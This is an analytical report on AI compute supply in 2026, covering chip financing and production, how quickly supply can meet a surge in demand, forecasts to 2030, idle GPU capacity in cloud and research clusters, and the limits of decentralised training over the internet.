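Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of current income. Now all except Microsoft have capital expenditure above their cash flow from operations. This had never happened to Google in its 22 years as a public company. They need outside money to cover the difference. During 2026, AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle sold or priced more than $300 billion in shares, and several hyperscalers also borrowed.

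Investors have mostly supplied the money. Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI $122 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI compute. At October's rate, the industry's annual revenue was $345 billion. That was 4.2 times as much as a year earlier, and revenue has been growing faster than investment.

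OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion, short of the $30 billion the company had hoped for. That is a warning sign, although one round does not show that money is running out. Finance is the limit that could tighten with the least notice, because investors can change their minds much faster than a memory company can build a factory.

### Can the industry catch up in six months?

In 2014, MIRI wrote optimistically that the semiconductor industry catches up within six months when its book-to-bill ratio (new orders divided by orders filled in the same period) is as high as 1.4. At that ratio, customers order 40% more than they receive.

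MIRI's summary kept the most favourable number from Naik's notes, but the section containing the calculation is less optimistic. Supply took six to nine months to reach the earlier level of demand when the ratio was 1.4 or higher, and three to six months when it was nearer 1.2. Naik thought the industry would need a few years to increase computing capacity dramatically.

The data also fit the question poorly. Naik took the ratios from SEMI, a trade association whose series covered makers of chip-making equipment. A chip company that receives its machines on time still has to install them and start production. Supply also caught up only with demand at the time of the orders. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by 58% in six months and doubles in nine, so a supplier that has filled the old orders is already far behind on the new ones.

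MIRI also cited Litecoin, a digital currency whose designers had tried to make specialised chips useless for producing it. Within two years of its launch, companies were about to ship such chips. This is a reasonable guide to how long it takes to design a chip for a new task, but not to how quickly manufacturers could make millions of them.

The surge of 2023 followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Epoch AI's data, sales of AI compute more than tripled in six months, from about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 394,000 in the third. That is a much bigger increase than the 40% in MIRI's answer.

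Much of this came from better chips. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia's sales of its main data-centre chips grew 2.7-fold in units but 5.8-fold in H100e, as customers moved from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia began selling the H100 in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The industry also started from a small base and could take wafers from other uses. A new surge would have fewer of these advantages.

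Output rose quickly in 2023 but didn't catch up with demand. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, advanced wafers, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that the company was out of GPUs. A month later, more than two years into the shortage, Oracle's then head, Safra Catz, said Oracle was still turning customers away or asking them to wait.

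The same thing is happening in 2026 on a much larger scale. Makers sell about 2.5 times as much compute as a year ago. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview updated in November, says demand still exceeds supply. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February that he knew of no relief before 2028.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI tokens with demand. It estimates that if the world's Blackwell chips all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million with the long requests typical of AI agents. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It appeared to be growing tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for supply. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

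These ranges are too wide to prove that there was a shortage in May 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models they run are, and a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a large model. The growth rates are better evidence than the levels, though a higher price would also reduce demand for tokens.

Suppliers can still deliver large increases quickly when their customers have reserved the capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, and that the total computing power of these shipments doubled. Some of the memory and packaging in those chips would otherwise have gone to other designers, so one designer's increase overstates how quickly the whole industry can expand output.

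MIRI therefore underestimated both how fast output can rise and how long supply takes to meet demand. Output tripled within six months in 2023, when better chips and borrowed factory capacity were available, but the shortage has still not ended more than three years into the current boom.

### What a sudden doubling of demand could buy

Suppose a government or a group of companies decided at the end of 2026 to order as much AI compute as all existing customers combined. Chip makers already double their output about every nine months, but existing customers expect to receive that increase, so chip makers would have to double output again, on top of the planned doubling, to supply the new buyer.

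**After six months**, there would be very little extra output. TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and packages them with their memory about eight weeks before, so every chip due in the first four months is already in production. Chips from extra wafers could follow, but they would need memory that the manufacturers have already sold.

The new buyer would mostly get chips by outbidding others, so the world total would hardly change. On present trends, makers will sell about 28 million H100e in those six months. Half of that would be 14 million, or eight times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The buyer would probably get much less, because the chips alone would cost $180–230 billion at Nvidia's earlier GB200 prices, and existing customers have contracts and would bid as well.

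**After one year**, output could be somewhat higher than planned. If TSMC expanded packaging 2.6-fold, as it did in 2024, instead of 1.9-fold, as in 2025, it could package about 40% more chips, which is a rough upper limit. Memory makers would have to keep pace, and they expect to be short of capacity through 2027. An increase of 10 or 20% over existing plans seems more likely, although no published model tests this case.

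**After three years**, new wafer and memory factories could be working. Output could then plausibly be double what companies plan today, as long as the buyer committed the money at the start and promised to keep buying. Without that promise, suppliers would fear that demand might collapse just as the factories opened. Data centres and power supplies would need to grow at the same rate. This is close to what Naik meant by "a few years".

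### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Romeo Dean wrote the best-known forecast of the world total in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean expected the stock of AI compute to grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. He assumed that chip production would rise by about 65% a year and chip efficiency by about 35%.

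Dean's hardware forecast has been slightly too low so far. It started from nearly the same stock as Epoch AI's quarterly data imply for March 2025. At the forecast growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, the total would have reached 28 million H100e by June 2026, but the estimate is 33 million. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million around September 2027. These figures support the forecast, but hardware growth is only one of the scenario's assumptions.

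Forecasts for the largest machines have also been low. In 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The record for power at a single site has since doubled every ten months. Colossus 2, at its estimated size in November 2026, would need about 1.2 gigawatts if all its chips were as efficient as the GB200. At the recent growth rate, the record would reach 9 gigawatts in 2029.

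Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considered how large a single training run could become. From the planned expansion of chip factories and forecasts of electricity supply, it concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. With 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 90 days, the run would require

2 × 10^29 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 64 million H100e

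Sixty-four million H100e is about twice all the AI compute sold by mid-2026. No known training run has come close; Grok 4's was 400 times smaller. Whether that amount will be a large share of the total in 2030 depends on how fast the total grows. The table starts from 33 million H100e in mid-2026 and does not subtract chips that owners retire.

| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
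| The stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 130 million H100e | 2 billion H100e |
| The stock doubles every year | 93 million | 750 million |
| Sales stay at the level of mid-2026 | 80 million | 170 million |

If the stock doubles every year, the run would take about 9% of the world's AI compute for three months. If sales stay flat, it would take more than a third, which a developer would find very hard to gather.

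The top row is hard to believe for 2030. OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 implies that its chips delivered about a third more computing per watt each year. If the whole industry keeps that up, 2 billion H100e will need about 460 gigawatts. That is about as much as the entire United States used on average, according to Naik's notes, which give American consumption as about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 457 gigawatts.

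Paying for this growth is just as difficult. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 30% more computing power each year, so for additions to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow 1.9-fold a year. The five hyperscalers' spending of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $920 billion a year. Four more years of 1.9-fold growth would bring this to more than $12 trillion a year, around a tenth of the world's present economic output.

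The 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth will slow for financial reasons. It calculates that the computing power of a frontier training system increases about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of the increase comes from higher spending, which cannot keep multiplying at that rate. Once budgets stop growing, compute can rise only as fast as chips get cheaper. AI revenue has grown quickly since the post appeared, which may delay the slowdown but doesn't remove the limit on spending growth.

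A small change in the growth rate makes a large difference over several years. Epoch AI's inference forecast projects that capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year until 2032, which would multiply it about 1,500 times in six years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would multiply about 240 times. In the year to June 2026, peak capacity grew more slowly than Epoch AI projected, but capacity for running AI agents grew faster.

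Spending forecasts suggest that growth may slow as early as 2027. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that hyperscalers' capital expenditure had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, as Epoch AI had projected. Analysts now expect the five largest companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. If they spend $1.2 trillion, that will be only 30% above their annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026. If chips improve at their usual pace, the amount of new AI compute being added will take more than a year to double unless the companies spend considerably more than analysts expect.

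## How much existing capacity stands idle?

New chips take months to make, so a project in a hurry would also look for unused time on existing chips. MIRI's third question in 2014 was how much capacity someone could gain by running existing machines near full load. Naik cites Hilbert and López's estimate that personal computers used only 6–9% of their installed capacity, so running them at full capacity would have multiplied their output 11 to 17 times. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an even lower figure for home computers, 0.1–1%.

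Hilbert and López's shares suggest that ordinary servers were about 28–42% busy in 2007, if personal computers were 6–9% busy. Servers did 11% of the world's general-purpose computing with 3% of the installed capacity, while personal computers did 52% with 66%. The estimate is rough because the shares are heavily rounded. The same calculation gives an impossible figure for supercomputers, above 1,000%. Naik's notes probably swap the installed shares of supercomputers (0.03%) and pocket calculators (0.3%), since a share of 0.3% would bring the figure down to 100% or somewhat more.

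An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner has a much stronger reason to keep it busy than the owner of a home computer does. Some AI chips still stand idle, for five reasons. The times in the table are approximate.

| Kind of slack | Who could put it to use | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered but not installed | The data-centre operator | Weeks to months |
| Installed chips that nobody has rented | The cloud company, by finding a customer | Hours to days |
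| Rented chips with no job to run | The customer, or someone who sublets from it | Minutes to hours |
| Chips that wait for data during a job | The programmers responsible for the job | Weeks to months of engineering |
| Chips kept free for peaks or failures | Whoever reserved them | Seconds to minutes, until the peak or failure comes |

On Epoch AI's figures, chips that had been delivered but not yet installed came to 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025. A new project could do little to speed up their installation, because operators already lose income for every week a chip sits uninstalled.

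### Unrented chips and rental prices

Cloud companies have raised prices in 2026, which suggests they have few unrented chips, since they would otherwise cut prices to attract customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search that spring for just 64 H100s or H200s. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out, and across the market customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis had also heard of customers subletting parts of their rented clusters, which puts some idle rented chips to work.

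The next table combines market prices with the list prices of the neocloud Nebius. The market prices come from the data company Silicon Data, and the iXBT article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reported them in early August. The Nebius prices come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Price per GPU-hour | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Market, January 2026 | just under $2 | just under $5 |
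| Market, early August 2026 | near $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| Nebius, until the end of September | $3.85 | $7.15 |
| Nebius, from 1 October | $4.50 | $8.50 |

Both sets of prices rose, but they are not comparable because Nebius's are for customers who rent on demand, without a long contract.

Prices rose unevenly through the year. In May Epoch AI put the increase for 2026 so far at about 30%. Another iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reports that rents for most chips fell in the first quarter, with those for the H100 and B200 dropping to about 23% below their January level. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that by mid-2026 spot prices (prices for immediate use) were more than 40% above their February low. A fall of 23% followed by a rise of 40% leaves a price 8% higher than at the start. The size of the increase in early 2026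 depends heavily on the starting month and the type of contract.

In late October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from Ornn Data, another price tracker. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives the increases in rental prices since January as 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. iXBT reports 143%, 111% and 54% from the same source. One of the outlets may have confused the price increase with a different measure, since Asianet Newsable also reports that prices exceeded normal depreciation by 9% to 143%. In both reports, even the four-year-old H100 costs at least a third more to rent than it did in January.

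These prices are good evidence that few chips are unrented, but they are much weaker evidence of how many rented chips are idle. A company that fears it won't find more capacity later has a reason to keep renting chips it doesn't need today, and doing so pushes prices up further.

### What the chips at Alibaba were doing

Researchers study how customers use their chips through job logs, which record what each job requested and how heavily it used the hardware. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a log from the Chinese company Alibaba that covers six months of 2025 and 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 departments. Earlier public logs covered fewer than 7,000 GPUs each. The log excludes the training of Alibaba's largest models, which normally takes place on separate clusters.

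At Alibaba, jobs with guaranteed access were allocated 68% of the GPUs. Alibaba also runs spot jobs, which cost less but are stopped when a guaranteed job needs their GPUs. Together, the two kinds of job were allocated 93%.

Much of the gap that spot jobs fill is capacity that departments reserve for daily peaks, equipment failures and special events. Alibaba pays departments a rebate for putting these chips on standby when they don't need them. The standby capacity peaks around midnight, at up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and spot jobs use about 90% of it on average. When a department wants its chips back, the spot job releases them in 13 seconds on average and within 48 seconds in 95% of cases. Other projects can therefore borrow reserve capacity almost immediately, though they can lose it in under a minute.

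Some idle GPUs can't run the jobs that are waiting. If a job takes two GPUs in an eight-GPU server, the other six can't run a job that needs all eight. A server can also run out of ordinary processor cores while some of its GPUs are still idle. A job that needed eight GPUs and 128 processor cores couldn't use 28% of Alibaba's idle GPUs.

Large jobs are even harder to place, because they run best when all their chips connect to the same network switch. Li and colleagues calculated how many jobs of 256 GPUs each the cluster could have started on its free chips. With Nvidia's H20s, it could have started 15 if each job's chips could be spread across switches, but only four if they had to share one. With A100s, the number fell from three to zero. Alibaba recovers some of this space by moving running jobs closer together, which reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20% in a test on past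 data. It can't move everything, because users have marked 40% of tasks as too important to disturb.

A claimed GPU may not be running anything either. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined 40 million records from the same log and found that in 53% of them the job had a place on a server with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. This figure counts records of any length, not GPU time, and about four-fifths of them come from offline inference, much of it brief. More than 90% of the training jobs did become ready. When Zhang and Liao simulated the cluster with jobs admitted in order of arrival, jobs that never became ready held 44% of the GPUs. The simulation doesn't measure actual GPU time, but it is a reason not to treat the 93% claimed as the share in use.

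### Chips that wait for data

Even a running job can leave most of a chip's computing capacity unused. For online inference, Alibaba's largest category of work, the median activity of the chips' calculating units was only 6%. Generative models filled 94% of the chips' memory but kept only 5% of the calculating units busy.

The reason is that a language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again, although one reading can serve many users at once. Epoch AI worked this out for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, assuming 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per user. At the speeds on the data sheet, a group of *B* users requires

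arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

memory traffic: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The arithmetic and the memory traffic can happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 919, so the calculating units work about 16% of the time. They become fully busy at about 870 users. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and got the best fit by assuming 65% of the listed arithmetic speed and 30% of the listed memory speed.

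An operator with more customers can get more out of each chip by serving them together, though each customer waits somewhat longer. Letting someone else's job use a chip's spare arithmetic capacity is much harder, because the first job has usually filled the memory. One job can also slow down another, which is why Alibaba's users rarely share GPUs.

Measurements at universities show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. GPUs assigned to jobs that lasted at least two hours, a cutoff that excludes most debugging, were active 61% of the time. For 15% of the time a program was loaded but almost inactive, often just after a data transfer. For the remaining 24% no program was loaded, for example because the job was still downloading a model.

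*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) finds that half of all jobs on another university cluster, with 319 GPUs, kept the calculating units less than 5% active on average. This result counts a five-minute test the same as a week of training, so it probably understates how busy the cluster was. University clusters also host many beginners and experiments, and a company that pays market rent for its chips is likely to manage them more strictly.

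Older studies gave low figures for industry as well. Zhang and Liao cite a 2025 survey of earlier research that put typical GPU utilisation at 25–50% in the clusters of Alibaba, Microsoft, the Chinese company SenseTime and others. They also cite Cast AI's average of only 5% across more than 23,000 business clusters. Cast AI sells software that reduces such waste, and counting by cluster gives small clusters the same weight as large ones. Use appears heavier in a 2023 log from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. According to *Harvest* (2026), half the GPUs in one of its clusters had more than 75% of their memory in use. Full memory shows that a job occupies a chip, but the chip's calculating units may still be mostly idle, as at Alibaba.

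### How close training runs come to peak speed

Training keeps chips busier than inference does, but they still run far below their peak speed. Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the amount of arithmetic the model strictly requires divided by the amount the chips could do at peak speed in the same time.

| Training run | Average MFU |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, on H100s (2024) | 38–43% |
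| EngGPT2, main training, up to 512 GPUs (2026) | 21% |
| EngGPT2, middle stage, 64 GPUs | 8% |
| Beam, while running steadily (2026) | 21% |
| Beam, including slow periods after restarts | 18% |

The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and the others come from the developers' own reports, *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The table suggests that reaching the 40% used in the earlier example of a training run takes a strong team, so a new project can't safely assume it. At 21%, a million H100e would need 171 days for the run that takes 90 days at 40%. The table doesn't show that efficiency has fallen since 2024, because the models differ and Meta had far more money and engineers to spend on tuning.

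MFU also depends on what the developer counts. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200s whose reported MFU rose from 26% to 33% when the formula included this repeated work, close to the 34% that the study's fleet-wide measure gave. Beam's 21% excludes repeated work, so its chips may have been busier than the table suggests.

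Nobody else can use the 60–80% of peak speed that a training job leaves idle, because the job occupies the whole chip and the calculating units pause too briefly to lend out. Only the developer's engineers can recover the loss, by rewriting software. Raising utilization (MFU) from 21% to 40% would add almost as much computing power as doubling the number of chips.

### Under-used data centres in China

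Reports of empty AI data centres have mainly been about China, whose government has planned to pool the spare capacity and sell it. ChinaTalk assumes, based on conversations, that only 20% of the country's AI chips are working at any moment. Alibaba's figure of 93% comes from a log. Both figures could be right if the idle chips belong mostly to other operators, or if ChinaTalk's contacts, unlike Alibaba, didn't count a chip as working just because a job had claimed it.

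Alibaba's log also suggests one reason chips in China stand idle. Its cluster includes another supplier's chip, code-named XPU-A, which has more memory and a higher peak speed than Nvidia's H20. At first it ran generative models at only 80% of the H20's speed, because standard software didn't suit its design. Guaranteed jobs took up just 43% of these chips, the lowest share of any type in the cluster. After Alibaba's engineers rewrote parts of the software, demand for the chips from guaranteed jobs rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. A data centre with similar chips but no such engineers could stay half idle during a shortage.

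Rental prices for Nvidia chips suggest that any surplus has shrunk. In 2024 small Chinese cloud companies rented out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with $10 in the United States, according to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*, citing the Financial Times. By September 2026 prices for existing Nvidia cards in China had "surged across the board", according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. In October a buyer in Beijing offered 88,000 yuan a month for each H100 server, according to the same publisher's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. With eight GPUs in a server, that is about 15 yuan, or just over $2, per GPU-hour.

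These prices are for the chips that customers want most, so data centres with Chinese chips, or in places with poor network connections, could still have plenty of idle capacity. A national pool would help them find customers for small jobs that can run anywhere. But it would not turn scattered chips into one training cluster. Even Alibaba, which runs its own GPUs under a single scheduler, had trouble finding 256 free ones on the same switch.

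### How much could a project recover?

Suppose that the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 were busy 60% of the time, and that their operators could raise this to 90%:

16 million × (0.90 − 0.60) = 4.8 million H100e

That is 2.8 times as much as OpenAI had. The starting figure is an assumption, close to the 61% that Lei and colleagues measured at a university. If commercial chips resemble Alibaba's and 93% of them are already assigned to jobs, filling empty chips would add no capacity, and a new project would have to displace spot jobs that are doing useful work.

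Even if the 60% figure were right, a project couldn't use all 4.8 million idle chips, because they are scattered. The free chips in one Alibaba cluster give a rough idea of the loss. If 28% of the idle chips can't take an eight-GPU job that needs many processor cores, as in that cluster, 3.5 million remain. If the project needs blocks of 256 GPUs on one switch and only four out of 15 possible jobs fit, as with Alibaba's H20s, 1.3 million remain. Both fractions could be quite different in other clusters.

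Training on borrowed reserve capacity causes another loss, because owners can take their chips back. A training run normally needs all its chips at once, so it may have to stop whenever this happens. It must then repeat the work done since its last save and takes time to get back to full speed. Restarts of this kind reduced Beam's average speed by about a seventh, even though nobody was trying to reclaim its cluster. Inference and small experiments, which account for a large part of what AI developers do, are much less affected by interruptions.

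Electricity supply may also limit how much idle capacity can be used. Over a month, the GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied used 42% of the energy they would have used running constantly at their rated power. An operator that planned its power supply around normal use might not be able to run every chip at full power at once.

The idle hours are also spread across thousands of customers, many of whom don't want strangers' programs running alongside their data. No company can direct all these customers, and the price of persuading them to share their idle hours has been rising since the spring.

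Idle capacity is also small compared with new production. Even the full 4.8 million H100e would equal less than two months of sales at the estimated mid-2026 rate. But idle chips are available sooner than new ones, because they already have power, cooling and a network, and a scheduler can start a job on them within minutes.

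## Can scattered computers work on one AI project?

A project that gathered idle chips from thousands of owners could give many of them small, separate jobs. But their combined speed would overstate how large a model the project could train, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave most of their speed unused. Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic and have trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though with only about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4.

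### Why chips must exchange results

In the simplest form of large-scale training, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. The groups process different batches of text, and each calculates how every parameter should change. They then average their results and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Chips in one data centre do this several times a second, according to the Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

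One update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. The time needed to send it once depends on the link:

1,600 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 4 seconds

1,600 gigabits ÷ 0.1 gigabits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

The higher speed is typical of a fast link between servers in a data centre, and the lower one (100 megabits per second) is typical of a decent home connection. Large runs need many updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number at about 235,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 4.4 hours each, that many updates would take about 120 years to send, even for the smaller model in the example. Epoch AI's own calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives 5,000 years, assuming four bytes per parameter and a home upload speed of 60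 megabits per second.

Even at 400 gigabits per second, sending 235,000 updates takes 11 days. Data-centre operators avoid most of this delay by using many links in parallel and sending results while the chips work on the next ones.

Models too large for one chip create more traffic, because operators spread the layers over several chips that pass intermediate results to one another. Operators keep the heaviest traffic inside a single server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, roughly ten times as much as links between servers (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). All the chips also have to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop the run. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s.

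Fast links allow larger training runs, but moving data still limits the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that data movement limits runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run but only a tenth of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Processing more text between updates to the model might raise the limit.

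### Linked data centres

A company that can't get enough electricity at one site can spread a training run over several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, which faces much harder obstacles. A hyperscaler owns its sites and can fill them with similar chips and connect them with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be split among a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Google were building linked gigawatt-scale data centres by the end of 2025.

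If each site holds a full copy of the 100-billion-parameter model and the link between sites carries 10 terabits per second, sending the 200-gigabyte update takes 0.16 seconds. Distance adds little delay; Naik put a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York at 13 milliseconds on the fast cables of 2014. A training run can tolerate such a delay once per update, but a model's layers exchange data far more often, so it is much easier to keep each full copy at one site.

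### Synchronising less often

Groups without dedicated fibre need to communicate less. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for up to several hundred steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and shares the difference.
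4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model. They add momentum, which means that part of the previous rounds' movement carries over.
5. All sites copy the new shared model and begin again.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that training a model this way across eight sites worked as well as fully synchronised training, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, one 4.4-hour exchange every 500 steps adds an average of 32 seconds per step. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 reduces this to 8 seconds. Later versions of the method also send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips hardly have to wait.

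DiLoCo makes training less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculated from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight harms the model as much as dividing its training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralised one. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 sites, so the true penalty could be quite different.

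The original method also makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait by having a coordinator merge whichever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, chips split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single group that shrinks when chips fail. The two setups produced models with almost the same test scores. The method also let two generations of Google's TPUs work on one model without leaving the faster chips idle.

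In another experiment, they added chips for half of a run's computation, as might happen if customers left them free at night. Doubling the number of groups during those periods shortened the run by 25%, and quadrupling it shortened the run by 38%. Ordinary data parallelism gained nothing from the doubling. The 25% and 38% savings match what arithmetic predicts if adding chips takes no time, so a real run would probably save somewhat less. The largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

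### The largest runs over the internet

The table compares three completed runs whose participants communicated over the open internet.

| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Pluralis-8B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 0.5 trillion tokens |
| Computation | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
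| Hardware at one time | Up to 112 H100s | About 135 B200s | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the organiser's |
| Efficiency | Computing 82% of the time | Computing 94.5% of the time | 63% of the output of an H100 cluster with the same peak speed |

The computation figure for Covenant-72B is an estimate based on the usual rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The efficiency figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three methods.

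*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone could join, though each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200 data-centre chips. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain. On average 17 of them contributed at a time, each training alone for 20 minutes and then spending 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly better on a broad exam-style test (67.1% against 65.6%) and worse on a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%).

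The 94.5% figure doesn't count some wasted work. The system scored participants' updates and merged only the best, to guard against faulty or dishonest participants. On average, 24 participants submitted updates but only 17 had theirs merged, so almost a third of the submissions were not used.

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed so many chips because it had to hold the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) identifies this requirement as a basic limit on training outside data centres. The model's 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times more memory. A good gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes.

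Pluralis, a company that develops ways to train AI models over the internet, avoided this limit by dividing its model into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage and sent its results, compressed about 100-fold, to a machine with the next stage. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps. Contributors needed a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Machines from 330 contributors took part over 40 days, and most used consumer cards.

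Few of these machines were typical home computers. Half had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and half had connections faster than 700 megabits per second, so many were probably servers fitted with gaming cards. Pluralis also ran every machine in the first and last stages itself.

By Avraham and colleagues' figures, the machines had a combined 16-bit peak speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about the same as 40 H100s. Given the 63% efficiency, about 25 H100s in one building could have done the same work. The run showed that training can continue while machines come and go, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Its training error was only slightly higher than that of a centralised comparison run, but that run used the same compression, so the gap doesn't include any loss of quality from compression.

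### Work that needs less communication

Inference is much easier to spread out because each request is independent. The main restriction is that the model must fit in the machine's memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good gaming card can hold. The largest models need several closely linked chips even to serve one user, so each site running one would need at least a full server.

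Generating training data is a form of inference, and it has become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The copies can keep working with a version that is two to five updates old while the new one is being sent. The company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on more than 800 scattered nodes. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model. However, Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

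Small experiments can also run on separate clusters. Inference and experiments take up most of a frontier developer's compute, so the developer could move much of its work to scattered machines and free its best-connected chips for a large training run.

Even independent jobs take longer on other people's machines. *A Performance/Cost Evaluation for a GPU-Based Drug Discovery Application on Volunteer Computing* describes a simulation that took 2.5 hours on the researchers' own hardware but up to 10.8 hours when volunteers' computers ran it and returned the results.

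### What each kind of machine could add

| Machines | Main limits | Suitable AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Home graphics cards | Memory, upload speed, owners switching them off | Running small models, generating data, single stages of a training run |
| Game consoles | Memory, software that the maker controls | Little without the maker's help |
| Phones | Memory, heat, battery | Running very small models |
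| University clusters | Size, other users | Experiments, or one site in a DiLoCo run |
| Bitcoin-mining chips | Circuits built for one calculation | None |

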